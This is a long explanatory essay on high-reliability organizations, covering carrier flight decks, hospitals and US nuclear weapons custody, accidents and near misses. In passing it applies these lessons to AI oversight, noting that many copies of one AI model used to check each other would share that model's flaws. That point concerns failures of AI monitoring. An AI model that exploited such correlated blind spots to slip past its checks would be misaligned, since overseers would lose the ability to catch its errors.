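The cables that stop a landing aircraft run to four arresting-gear engines below deck, and the crew must set each engine for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. A setting that is too heavy can pull out the aircraft's tailhook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck into the sea. On a busy day the crew makes between 600 and 1,000 of these settings.

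Separate teams in separate compartments set the four engines by hand, so a slip by one team affects only one engine. Only a mistake in the ship's control tower could make all four settings wrong at once, and the Navy put further checks there. Two other stations repeat the settings aloud, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Rochlin and his colleagues at first found most of this chatter incoherent. They later realized that experienced sailors hardly listen to the words, but react almost instantly when something doesn't fit the routine they expect.

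The Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987, while the researchers were aboard, bringing the total to about a million settings. No recorded setting error had caused the ship to lose an aircraft. Veterans guessed that the whole US fleet had seen six or seven serious errors in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate at about one in a million.

That is a very low rate, but the Enterprise's own record is not enough to establish how low. If the true rate were one in a million, a ship would still have a better than one in three chance of a perfect record after a million settings. The Navy also didn't document setting errors that somebody caught and corrected. Counting these near misses would have shown how often the ship relied on its last check.

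### Rules, rank and extra eyes

Rochlin and his colleagues call the Navy's flight manuals "the book of historical errors" because they mostly forbid things that have already gone wrong. They contain much less about how to make the whole ship work smoothly, and probably nobody in the Navy knows all of that. The Carl Vinson once tried to install a computer system that needed almost complete information about the ship's operations. In retrospect, the researchers thought collecting that information was nearly impossible without a large special effort.

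Authority on a carrier changes with the situation. During routine work, orders come down a steep chain of command. When the pace picks up, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, because events on the flight deck can move too fast for anyone to consult a superior. In an emergency, people switch to responses they have rehearsed. The researchers had expected a ship run strictly by the rules, with constant formal orders and salutes, and were surprised by how collegial flight operations were.

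Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations, and must do so when the circumstances call for it. Superiors may later review and even criticize the decision, but they don't penalize the sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

La Porte and Consolini found that extra people gather to watch when the workload peaks. A controller with a crowded radar screen may have colleagues standing behind, looking for anything the controller might miss. In the room where a carrier's officers would direct a battle, several people are "just watching" even in calm periods. Many workers would find being watched insulting, but carrier crews generally take it as help.

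These organizations held debriefings immediately, while people still remembered what had happened. Their members were also unusually willing to report errors and possible failures, and Dekker and colleagues write that managers rewarded them for doing so rather than blaming them.

La Porte and Consolini describe the decisions facing such an organization as a problem with three parts. The organization should extend formal rules and calculation as far as its knowledge allows. Beyond that, people have to use judgment and make small adjustments, checking the results closely enough to improve. Throughout, they must stay alert for surprises and lapses that could grow into an unrecoverable failure. These aims conflict, since a crew that trusts its procedures enough to follow them quickly may be slower to notice when one doesn't fit the situation.

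The Navy manages all this with a crew that seems badly suited to it. Many are about 20 years old, and almost everyone aboard is replaced within about forty months. Officers often move to a new job when they have barely learned the last one. Rochlin and colleagues admit that the turnover is a strain and that useful innovations often get lost, but they think it makes the ship safer overall. Nearly everyone is teaching someone else while learning a job of their own, so the crew keeps having to explain and defend its routines. Chief petty officers, many of whom have served for years on similar ships, provide continuity.

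Some routines may survive for no good reason. Roberts retells an apocryphal story about an American artillery crew just before the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one soldier stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. No one knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the soldier was holding the horses, which were no longer there. Roberts thinks the organizations her group studied probably had such habits too, but that the researchers knew too little about the organizations' history to spot them. An outsider who copies a successful organization's routines may therefore copy some that do nothing.

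### Weick's substitutes for trial and error

In 1987 Karl Weick, a psychologist who soon joined the project, argued that organizations that can't risk learning by trial and error can instead use "imagination, vicarious experiences, stories, simulations, and other symbolic representations" of the technology. In his account, a strong culture spreads these among members, so that people who have never seen a disaster know what one would look like and how it might begin.

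Weick drew on examples from air traffic control and NASA. AHRQ PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a short US government summary of his article, reports his view that people must become more complex to match their technology. If a system can fail in more ways than its operators can recognize, they will miss some failures. Better communication and suitable delegation help because a group can notice more than one person can.

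The carriers provide some support for this. People changing posts carry lessons from ship to ship as "sea stories". Deck crews use a model of the flight deck to plan where to park aircraft. One of the researchers tried it and jammed the deck so completely that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side. The model let the researcher learn about locked decks without losing an aircraft.

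To Dulac and his co-authors, Weick's list sounds like what engineers already do in hazard analysis, where they work systematically through the ways a system could cause harm, except that stories are less rigorous and usually less complete. They add that some serious accidents have happened because organizations used incomplete methods instead of a proper analysis. This is a fair criticism of stories as a method for discovering hazards, but stories may still be better than a written analysis at getting a tired sailor to take a known hazard seriously.

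A bigger difficulty is that these organizations hadn't given up trial and error. La Porte and Consolini say the organizations do a great deal of it "in the small". Before it deploys, a carrier returning from a refit spends weeks handling individual aircraft, then many more weeks handling them at gradually increasing densities. The crew makes plenty of mistakes in this period, most of them survivable, and the dangerous operation at the end consists of tasks the crew has already practised many times.

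Rochlin and his colleagues observed one carrier that got slightly less of this practice because the Navy had cut two weeks from its training period to save money. The crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding ocean exercise. They succeeded, but the researchers judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher, and the crew were openly unhappy with their performance. The carrier's culture and stories were the same as before, but they didn't make up for the lost training. This is only one ship, and the researchers don't put a number on the risk.

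### Learning from lost aircraft

Carrier aviation also has a long history of accidents. In 1946 the Navy was flying propeller aircraft from straight decks and had become very good at it. Over the next few years it introduced jets, which needed new procedures for everything from launching to storing engines. It also replaced the straight deck with an angled one, so crews had to relearn how to launch, land and park. New lenses to guide pilots in to land and air traffic control radar put landings under centralized control from the ship. Rochlin and colleagues write that there were no books on how to fit the new equipment into existing routines and nowhere to practise except at sea, so crews learned on the job.

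Learning on the job with jets was dangerous, and the Navy's manuals recorded errors that people had already made. Roberts acknowledges that all the organizations in the study had taken many years to reach the performance her group observed. Air traffic controllers in the 1930s used blackboards and maps, marked aircraft with boat-shaped weights, and had no direct radio link to pilots.

Naval aviation accidents were still common not long before the Berkeley researchers went aboard. A federal audit report, *Naval Aircraft Accidents During Launch and Recovery Operations* (1979), counted 730 naval airplane accidents in five and a half years, or about one every three days. Only 29 were associated with launching and landing on carriers. The flight deck may therefore have been among the safer parts of naval aviation, but confirming this would require knowing how much flying went on elsewhere. The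 habits that impressed the researchers on deck apparently did not make naval flying as a whole free of accidents.

Rochlin and his colleagues didn't expect culture to replace this kind of experience. In 1987 the Soviet Union was fitting out a large nuclear carrier, and its navy had never operated one. Although the Soviets could learn something from watching decades of American operations, the researchers predicted that they would need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and that some people would die in the process unless the Soviets were remarkably lucky.

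So Weick's substitutes seem to work best for passing on lessons that someone has already learned through failure. A new sailor can draw on such lessons, but the first organization to attempt something has none. Developers of superhuman AI would have no predecessors to learn from, so they would have to rely on small-scale practice, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much that could teach them.

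### Were these the easy cases?

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues made a more fundamental criticism in 2009. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, they argued that the Berkeley group had picked systems that are comparatively easy to run safely. High-reliability researchers had offered the carriers and air traffic control as evidence against Perrow, who thought serious accidents were unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Leveson and her co-authors reply that these systems are neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors that hardly interact. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

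The Berkeley group had conceded much of this in a 1987 footnote. They wrote that civil controllers deliberately stay far from the limits of what is possible, for example by keeping aircraft five miles apart, whereas carriers work close to those limits. But Leveson and colleagues think carriers have slack too, at least in peacetime, when they can delay or divert aircraft.

Giving everyone the power to stop an operation is valuable mainly where stopping is known to be safe. Any sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing, and this rule works because there is usually little traffic around the ship, so calling off a landing is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing and climbs away may come dangerously close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot can't see the whole situation, so the airport has to solve the problem by changing its procedures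 or layout.

Leveson and her colleagues put the most emphasis on the organizations' technical knowledge. They quote La Porte and Consolini's own statement that people in these organizations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and have relatively stable technical processes. With that much knowledge, they say, standard safety methods make it relatively easy to lower the risk. Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the Space Shuttle. It had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, either alone or if a backup also failed, and at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with potential problems unresolved. Engineers had known for two decades that foam came off the external tank during launch and still didn't fully understand why.

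The Navy knows very well how a cable stops a jet, but Rochlin observed that probably nobody in the Navy understands everything that happens on a carrier. No one can hold in their head how thousands of such tasks fit together on a particular ship. Drills and constant communication are good at dealing with this kind of ignorance. They would do much less for a crew that didn't know how its cables worked, which is closer to the position of companies whose researchers can't yet fully explain how their AI models work.

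The criticism is weaker on conflicting goals. Leveson and her colleagues say that carriers in peacetime have no real conflict between safety and other goals, since their purpose is to launch and land aircraft safely and the Navy can call off flying in bad weather. But the Berkeley researchers saw frequent conflict, with officers bargaining every day over how to balance the mission against maintenance and training. Money also competed with safety when the Navy cut training short. The researchers also describe the Navy as a "can-do" organization that is visibly reluctant to admit it isn't ready.

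The Enterprise, one of the two ships Rochlin and his colleagues followed, ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego. Dulac and his co-authors treat this as evidence of how combat conditions affect such a ship. But Rochlin's team suggests that a demanding exercise, which combined parts of two usually separate ones, may have contributed. If so, pressure to do too much at once was a danger even in peacetime.

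### Reliability and safety

Leveson and colleagues also think the theory's name reflects a confusion between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its designers specified, over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can produce chemicals very reliably while poisoning its neighbours. By the usual calculation, nuclear plants with Chernobyl's design are extremely reliable, averaging 10,000 years between failures.

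Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified and every person makes a sensible decision. One analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster found that different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without knowing how their choices would interact. Checking each decision separately, even twice, would not have revealed the danger.

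Duplicate parts protect against random failures, because two parts are unlikely to break by chance at once, but they protect much less against failures with a shared cause. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off all the newly installed oil plugs. Carriers reduce the risk of shared failures by having separate teams set the arresting gear. Such failures would be harder to avoid if developers used many copies of one AI model to check each other, since the copies would share the model's flaws.

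High-reliability researchers and their allies have conceded several of these points. Dekker and colleagues agree that safety and reliability are different, and say the label "high reliability" fit the findings less and less well. The researchers began by studying errors and incidents, assuming that workers saw safety as minimizing them. But workers hardly thought of it that way. They saw safety as something they did every day, which included expecting to be surprised. Roberts likewise stresses that the organizations relied on a mindset as well as on backups and technology.

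That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about definitions, but it does not show that the mindset caused the good record. Leveson and her colleagues share Roberts's worry about studying only organizations picked for their reliability. A better test would compare good and bad performers, or study an organization not chosen for its record, as the political scientist Scott Sagan did with US nuclear weapons. The sociologist Diane Vaughan has at least studied both good and bad performers. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2023) describes air traffic control as her "negative case", an organization that mostly gets things right. Her earlier books were about organizations that went wrong, and one of them covered the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

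The two sides agree more than the debate suggests. Dulac and his co-authors accept that carriers have a very strong safety culture and think other organizations can and should copy many parts of it. La Porte warned in 1996 that the traits his group found might be necessary but not sufficient for high reliability, and were not ready for simple use elsewhere.

Dekker and his co-authors add that studying near misses is less useful in systems that are already extremely safe. In moderately safe systems, such as chemical plants and chartered flights, the factors behind small incidents also turn up in serious accidents, so people who study the incidents can prevent some of the accidents. In extremely safe systems, such as scheduled airlines, the rare disasters tend to emerge from normal operations. An organization running such a system could investigate every small incident thoroughly and still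 learn little about the accident that eventually happens.

### High reliability in hospitals

Health care has tried hard to borrow these practices, which makes it a useful test of whether they transfer. Anesthesiologists were the first to do so, adopting principles from aviation. By the mid-2000s, researchers and managers were regularly discussing high reliability in medicine, and the idea has grown steadily more popular since.

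Attempts to introduce high-reliability practices in hospitals have had disappointing results so far. In a chapter that Roberts summarizes, Peter Martelli notes that hospitals have not achieved uniformly reliable safety. He describes one of the larger attempts and finds significant gaps in knowledge about where the practices work, whether they transfer, and what an organization needs before it can sustain them. Hospitals' growing acceptance of the idea isn't evidence that patients are safer. "High-reliability organization" has also partly become a marketing label, which Roberts finds disconcerting. Weick worried that an organization that had earned the title might feel free to move on to other things.

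Leveson and her colleagues suggest one reason for the difficulty. A carrier can usually postpone a landing, but a doctor who postpones treatment leaves the patient with the disease, and one who goes ahead exposes the patient to side effects. Telling the staff to put safety first doesn't help them choose between two dangers. They need a way to estimate both risks and someone with the authority to decide how much of each to accept.

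## Custody of US nuclear weapons: accidents, near misses and what was learned

US political leaders want their nuclear weapons always to work when they order an attack, even after an enemy has struck first, but never to explode by accident or without an order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called these two demands the "always/never dilemma". Scott Sagan used the phrase in a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, and wrote that military commanders "have been asked to do the impossible".

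No US weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, so the military has never had that failure to learn from. But it has had plenty of warnings. Bombers have crashed with nuclear weapons aboard, and radar stations have reported attacks that weren't happening. Barak expects AI to give similar warnings before it causes a catastrophe. The nuclear record helps in judging how useful those warnings would be, because organizations often changed very little after an accident or false alarm.

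### How custody works

Custody means keeping weapons under authorized control in storage, in transit and on alert. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so that one disturbed or disloyal person can't tamper with a weapon. Screening programmes check the health, conduct and reliability of everyone who works near weapons and remove people when doubts arise. This makes it less likely that two unreliable people will be on duty together.

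Coded locks stop a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that its crew doesn't normally hold. They protect against thieves and against a crew that decides to act on its own. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents, says the risks of seizure and unauthorized use influenced American efforts to tighten control over the arsenal. Inspections are supposed to reveal whether units are following the rules.

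Preventing a bomb from going off in a plane crash depends on the weapon's design, not on custody. That design was severely tested in 1961, when a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina.

Safeguards can also slow down a launch, which makes them tempting to bypass in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, staff at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were hurrying to get the base's first Minuteman missiles ready. According to a list of mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, no armed guards were free to bring the launch-enabling equipment and codes from their usual separate storage, so crews put everything in the silo. Without that separation, one person could have launched an armed missile.

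### Sagan's test of the two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to test high-reliability theory against normal accident theory. He summarizes the argument in his half of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Waltz thought new nuclear states would look after their weapons because they had every incentive to do so. Sagan replied that a state's incentives don't determine what its organizations do, because the people in them have limited information and their own interests.

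| Strategy | How it is supposed to help | How Sagan thinks it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Backup devices and repeated checks | One catches what another misses | They make the system harder to understand and can fail together. Units may add them to gain resources or to look active after an accident |
| Learning by trial and error | People fix problems once they appear | Leaders blame junior staff, who then avoid reporting incidents |
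| Strong discipline and shared culture | Members behave safely without constant supervision | Members may protect the organization's reputation, dismiss critics and cover things up |

Perrow's theory was mainly about how systems are built, and Sagan added politics to it. Some commanders may care most about safety while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their next promotion. These conflicts affect which systems get built and what people learn from them.

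Sagan chose American nuclear forces because they should have been a hard case for a pessimist about safety. The military was highly professional and under strong civilian control, and an accident could have been disastrous for everyone involved. Robertson's review of *The Limits of Safety* describes how Sagan compared the theories against the Cuban crisis, the early warning system and a 1968 bomber crash at Thule, Greenland. Sagan then used the nuclear alert of 1973 to check whether the military had learned from its earlier mistakes.

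The archives contained many more near misses than outsiders had known about, and other researchers have found the same. The Pentagon has long said that there were no more than 32 serious accidents. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), the journalist argues that the Pentagon's list contains errors and omits important events. Blair (2014), reviewing Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, reports that Schlosser obtained a document listing at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents from 1950 through 1968. That figure counts weapons rather than events and covers far more than the serious accidents, so it doesn't mean there were 1,200 close calls. It does suggest how much experience the military could learn from.

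### The false attack on Tampa

On the morning of October 28, 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis was ending, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a nuclear attack appeared to be under way. They told NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, to expect an impact 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. NORAD alerted its whole command. After 9:02 passed without an explosion, the operators found out that somebody had been running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba, and that a real satellite had come over the horizon at the same time.

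The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation list, which follows Sagan where accounts differ, explains why nobody caught the mistake sooner. Other radars covering the same area could have exposed the error, but they weren't operating. The facility that normally gave Moorestown advance notice of satellites had been assigned other work because of the crisis. As a result, a routine test and a routine satellite pass caused confusion when a false alarm was most dangerous. This fits Perrow's theory well, since each event was harmless on its own and the trouble came from the combination.

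Seventeen years later, on November 9, 1979, another tape caused a worse alarm. An exercise tape running on the live computer system made screens at four command centers show a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Officers began preparing to retaliate, and several aircraft took off, including the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Radar stations and satellites had detected nothing, so the officers called off the alert after six minutes. Congress's auditors investigated, and the military finally built a separate facility for running test tapes.

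The military had improved its defences against this error by 1979, when working radars and satellites quickly settled the question, but it hadn't removed the cause. Sagan says commanders likewise didn't change the relevant procedures after the incidents he studied from October 1962, and repeated many of the risky operations during the alert of 1973.

Learning was faster in a few cases. On October 26, 1962, a missile on a normal test flight from Florida briefly worried the Moorestown operators, and the military then ordered that warning sites be told about test launches in advance. That August, a bomber crew had made a navigational error and flown within 300 miles of Soviet airspace, and commanders decided to switch to a less provocative route. But two months later they still hadn't issued the orders, so armed bombers flew the old route throughout the Cuban crisis.

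### The bomber over Thule

The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, kept some armed B-52s in the air around the clock. According to another National Security Archive page, Thomas Power, who led the command, saw these flights as insurance against a missile attack on the bombers' bases. One B-52 had the additional job of circling over Thule, where a large radar would give early warning of Soviet missiles.

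The bomber was meant as a safeguard. If the Strategic Air Command lost contact with Thule, its officers needed to know whether the equipment had failed or the Soviet Union had destroyed the base. NORAD had already installed "bomb alarms", sensors that would report the flash of a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command added the bomber because it wanted to be absolutely sure and to have a source of warning under its own control.

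The bomber proved useful on November 24, 1961, when every link between the command's headquarters and the warning sites failed at once. The telephone and telegraph lines were supposed to be independent, so a simultaneous failure looked suspicious, and bomber crews across the United States started their engines. Headquarters radioed the B-52 near Thule, and its crew contacted the radar station and confirmed that there had been no attack. The lines in fact all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

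On January 21, 1968, the monitoring bomber was carrying four hydrogen bombs. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) gives their yield as up to 1.45 megatons each. MiGFlug's *Thule 1968* (2026), an account on an aviation company's blog, traces the accident to foam cushions stowed on a hot-air outlet under a seat, which caught fire about six hours into the flight. Six of the seven crew members ejected and survived. The empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on sea ice about seven miles away. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off, scattering plutonium but causing no nuclear explosion.

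If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the bomb alarm at Thule would have shown red, and headquarters would have lost its direct radio link to the base and its link to the bomber. All three sources of warning, which were intended to prevent a mistake, would have indicated that an attack had begun. Officers would have struggled to guess that a US bomber was the cause, partly because the map of flight routes the president had approved showed none near Thule. Sagan writes that nobody at the Pentagon or the command's headquarters had imagined such an accident.

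It is hard to say how close this came to disaster. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, nobody at the time could guarantee that bombs of this type would not produce a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosives went off by accident. At Thule, the explosives in four of them went off without causing one, which is some evidence of safety but doesn't establish that the risk was very low. Even a nuclear explosion might not have led to war, since someone would still have had to order a retaliation. Either way, the safeguard was flawed, because the bomber could resolve a false alarm caused by a broken telephone line but also made possible an accident that could look exactly like an attack.

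### What changed after the crash

According to the Nuclear Information Project, the Strategic Air Command ordered nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft the next day. Between four and eight bombs had been in the air over Greenland continuously for almost a decade. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the flights were replaced by armed bombers waiting on runways, ready to take off. This removed the risk of a crash during a routine patrol while keeping much of the readiness.

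Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had already tried to reduce the flights in 1966, according to MiGFlug, but they were reduced only after the accident. People who value an operation often prevail over those who argue that it is too risky, until a visible failure settles the dispute.

However, the military seems to have learned only part of the lesson from the accident. Sagan found that the command continued to plan flights of nuclear-armed B-52s over the Thule radar in future crises. In December 1969 it was still briefing a Danish officer about a Thule monitoring mission. The crash had convinced people that carrying bombs on daily patrols was dangerous, but they apparently still didn't recognize that a bomber sent to check for an attack could itself create convincing evidence of one. Officers would have been most likely to believe that evidence during a crisis.

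### Why near misses taught so little

Sagan, who called one of his chapters "Learning by Trial and Terror", identifies several obstacles to learning. The first is that a near miss is ambiguous. On October 28, NORAD was wrong about an attack, but nobody retaliated, so an officer could count the episode as a success for the system. The Pentagon's own assessment of the Cuban crisis, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory quotes, credited the military with "an exemplary degree of professional competence and skill". Leveson and colleagues raise the same difficulty for Sagan's book, because its near misses could show either that the country was lucky or that its defences were good enough to stop each one from getting worse.

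The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes 20 mishaps and calculates that if each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing disaster, the chance of surviving them all would be 82 percent. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would be 98 percent. Survival was likely at either level of risk, so it is very weak evidence of which one is correct. A better estimate requires studying what kept each incident from becoming a disaster and whether it would work again.

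Blame makes this sort of study harder. When something goes wrong, leaders have a strong incentive to blame a junior person, because doing so clears the leaders and firing an operator is usually easier than redesigning a procedure. Junior staff know this, so they try not to report incidents that nobody else has noticed.

Mascini (1998), in *Risky Information*, found related biases in a much less secretive place. He analyzed 208 accident and near-accident reports from a large factory making fuel and basic chemicals. Employees judged close colleagues more leniently than people in other departments, and were more likely to leave out the question of responsibility when a near-accident involved a close colleague. In one case, a worker cut himself on glass in a scrap box. One supervisor's report mentioned poor light and called him blameless, while a more senior employee wrote that searching the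 boxes was forbidden. Anyone who read only one of these reports would have drawn a wrong or incomplete lesson.

Sagan reports that officers at Malmstrom had deliberately rigged their missiles so that they could launch them independently, a serious violation of the safety rules. When this was investigated after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. As a result, the people who could change the rules never learned that the rules had failed.

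Secrecy can have the same effect without anyone lying. NORAD's command post logs from part of the Cuban crisis remained classified for decades. The monitoring route over Thule was missing from the president's map. Denmark, which governed Greenland, was even less able to object. The National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"* describes how a Danish prime minister secretly went along with US nuclear deployments there, although some Danish officials worried about an accident. Airlines can learn from a competitor's crash because investigators publish their findings, but outsiders had to wait about thirty years for Sagan's account of the Cuban incidents.

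### The 1994 exchange

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* held a symposium on the book in 1994. Perrow was delighted with the book and wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". The high-reliability researchers were less pleased, and Mascini describes a rigorous debate over whether Sagan had stated their theory correctly.

In his reply, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte complained that Sagan had turned observations of a few unusual organizations into a general claim that good management can prevent serious accidents. The Berkeley group had set out to describe how those organizations worked, and didn't promise that others could avoid accidents by copying them. La Porte and Rochlin also disputed that the two schools were rivals. In their view, Perrow explained why dangerous systems tend to fail, while they studied how people sometimes keep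 such systems running safely for a long time.

This is a fair defence of what the Berkeley group had written, but it makes their work harder to test. If the theory never predicts that a particular organization will be safe, no near miss can count against it. Sagan responded by calling for a "political theory" of reliability that would explain when an organization's leaders want to learn and when they would rather not. He also argued that people ask more urgent questions about an event's causes when it has done serious damage, which would make near misses harder to learn from.

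A better reply from the high-reliability side would be that the Strategic Air Command wasn't a high-reliability organization in the full sense. It had the discipline, training and backup systems that Sagan associates with the theory, but it lacked the aircraft carriers' habit of reporting mistakes freely. This leaves open why such an important organization didn't develop the habit, and Sagan's account of blame and secrecy is a plausible answer.

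Sagan was less dismissive of the military than his critics might suggest. In the passage Milan reproduces, he wrote that the military had been less successful than people knew but more successful than they should reasonably have expected. He blamed the limits of organizations in general rather than incompetence. In *On the Brink*, his later review of Schlosser's book, he still warned that US nuclear policy too often appeared to assume accidents would not happen.

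### Six missing warheads

Some of the pressures Sagan described eased after the Cold War. The United States had fewer weapons and no longer kept its bombers ready to take off within minutes. But on August 30, 2007, the Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) reconstructs what happened. Minot was removing the warheads from old cruise missiles and sending the missiles to Barksdale under the wings of B-52s, six to a mounting called a pylon. Staff at Minot decided to replace one of the two pylons due to fly that day with another whose missiles had parts closer to expiring. They updated the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for their daily work, which still listed the original pylon. Nobody had prepared that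 pylon for the flight, so its missiles still had their warheads.

Four groups should have noticed the warheads. The crew that opened the storage building didn't check the missiles properly, and the convoy crew, the crew chief and the aircrew didn't do their own checks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* adds that the officer responsible for the final check on the aircraft inspected only one of the two pylons, which happened to have no warheads. After landing, the missiles sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

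If four independent checks each missed one error in ten, only one error in 10,000 would get past all four. The checks at Minot were not independent, because everyone expected the missiles to be harmless and so had the same reason to skip the check. This shared belief made the checks fail together, as a physical cause had made the telephone lines in Colorado fail together.

The shortcuts had developed gradually. The first check was supposed to take about 45 minutes and finish before anyone did anything else, but crews had begun attaching the tow vehicle during the check. Harmless missiles had once been marked with large signs and orange cones, but by 2007 Minot was using a single sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to compare serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover, though it still required this for the warheads of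 land-based missiles. Some crew members didn't think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant they had to look at it.

Each change saved time, and nothing bad happened until August 2007. Inspectors missed the gradual change in practice. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the review, told a Senate committee that inspections had become too limited to demonstrate readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Some covered the preparation of only one aircraft.

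Secrecy can't explain why the Pentagon missed the broader problem. Welch's group points out that authoritative reports had warned of declining attention to nuclear weapons for at least a decade, and quotes examples from 1995, 1998 and 2006. Those reports led to little lasting change. The flight to Barksdale harmed only "confidence and careers", but, as at Thule, the embarrassment led to more change than written warnings had.

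### The reviews and the missile crews

A second inquiry, *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management* (2008), looked for causes higher in the chain of command. The task force, chaired by former defense secretary James Schlesinger, also considered an earlier mistake in which the Air Force had shipped missile parts to Taiwan. It concluded that no senior Air Force leader "owned" the nuclear mission. Units with nuclear duties spent most of their time on conventional wars, and the service had cut nuclear training and education almost to nothing. The task force recommended putting bombers and missiles under a single command. By then the Air Force was tracking more than 180 corrective actions, and in 2009 it opened Global Strike Command to run both forces.

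The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* argues that Schlesinger's task force drifted from fixing the problems into promoting nuclear weapons, partly because its instructions asked it to strengthen confidence in the US deterrent. The complaint is reasonable, since a crew can check a missile for a warhead without having strong views on deterrence. Still, people who think their work is a dead end will probably do it less carefully, and the task force had evidence that the Air Force treated nuclear work as a dead end.

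A review about three and a half years after the Minot flight found progress. It also recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board: Air Force Nuclear Management Needs Improvements*. Three years earlier, the advice had been to inspect more thoroughly. The two recommendations are compatible, since a few demanding inspections can reveal more than many shallow ones, but the change shows how hard it was to find a level of scrutiny that helped.

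The next scandal came from the land-based missile units, which had looked like the healthiest part of the force. In 2008, Welch's group had described them as tightly focused on their mission. In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators had found the cheating while looking into illegal drugs. They eventually implicated about 90 officers, and nine commanders lost their posts.

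The pass mark on the tests was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions and treated anything below 100 percent as a failure. Deborah Lee James, then secretary of the Air Force, said after visiting the missile bases that the demand for perfection had created undue stress and fear. The tests were meant to reveal what officers didn't know. Punishing small errors gave officers a reason to hide them, so commanders learned very little from the excellent scores. The Air Force later made the tests pass or fail.

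Chuck Hagel, the defense secretary, ordered wider reviews and announced their results that November. He gave the example of a tool kit needed to attach warheads to missiles. The Air Force had 450 missiles at three bases and only one such kit, which crews had been sending from base to base by FedEx.

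## Nuclear weapon safety design: requirements that testing could not confirm

In 1968 the United States set limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion that were too strict for any amount of experience or testing to confirm. Engineers found another basis for confidence in weapon safety within a few years, but some older weapons without the new protections stayed on alert until 1990.

### One switch at Goldsboro

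Crews kept the nuclear material for early American bombs in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, often during flight. If the aircraft crashed first, the ordinary explosives might go off, but without the capsule there could be no nuclear explosion. This was very safe but slow, and nobody could insert a capsule into a missile warhead in flight. In the late 1950s designers switched to sealed weapons, which left the factory with the nuclear material already inside. Safety now depended on keeping electricity away from the detonators.

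Many of the safety switches ran on small motors powered by the aircraft's 28-volt supply, so a loose wire touching the wrong terminal could arm the bomb just as a crew member's control could. Other devices sensed the acceleration or air pressure that a weapon would experience on its way to a target. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) says that early safety calculations assumed that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon and that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. Analysts built elaborate probability models on such assumptions, but some of the assumptions had no technical basis and were badly wrong.

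On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell out as it broke up. One bomb broke apart on impact, and the other landed by parachute with little damage. *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver, 2014) describes a later memo by Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, the government laboratory responsible for the weapons' safety systems. Jones noted that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of the parachuted bomb's four safety mechanisms. The last was a low-voltage switch that happened to be set to "safe". Weapons had already been found flying with that switch enabled because of shorted wires or human error.

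Four safeguards offer less protection than they seem to, because a bomb that falls by accident goes through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose. Devices that recognize a drop are little help in that kind of accident.

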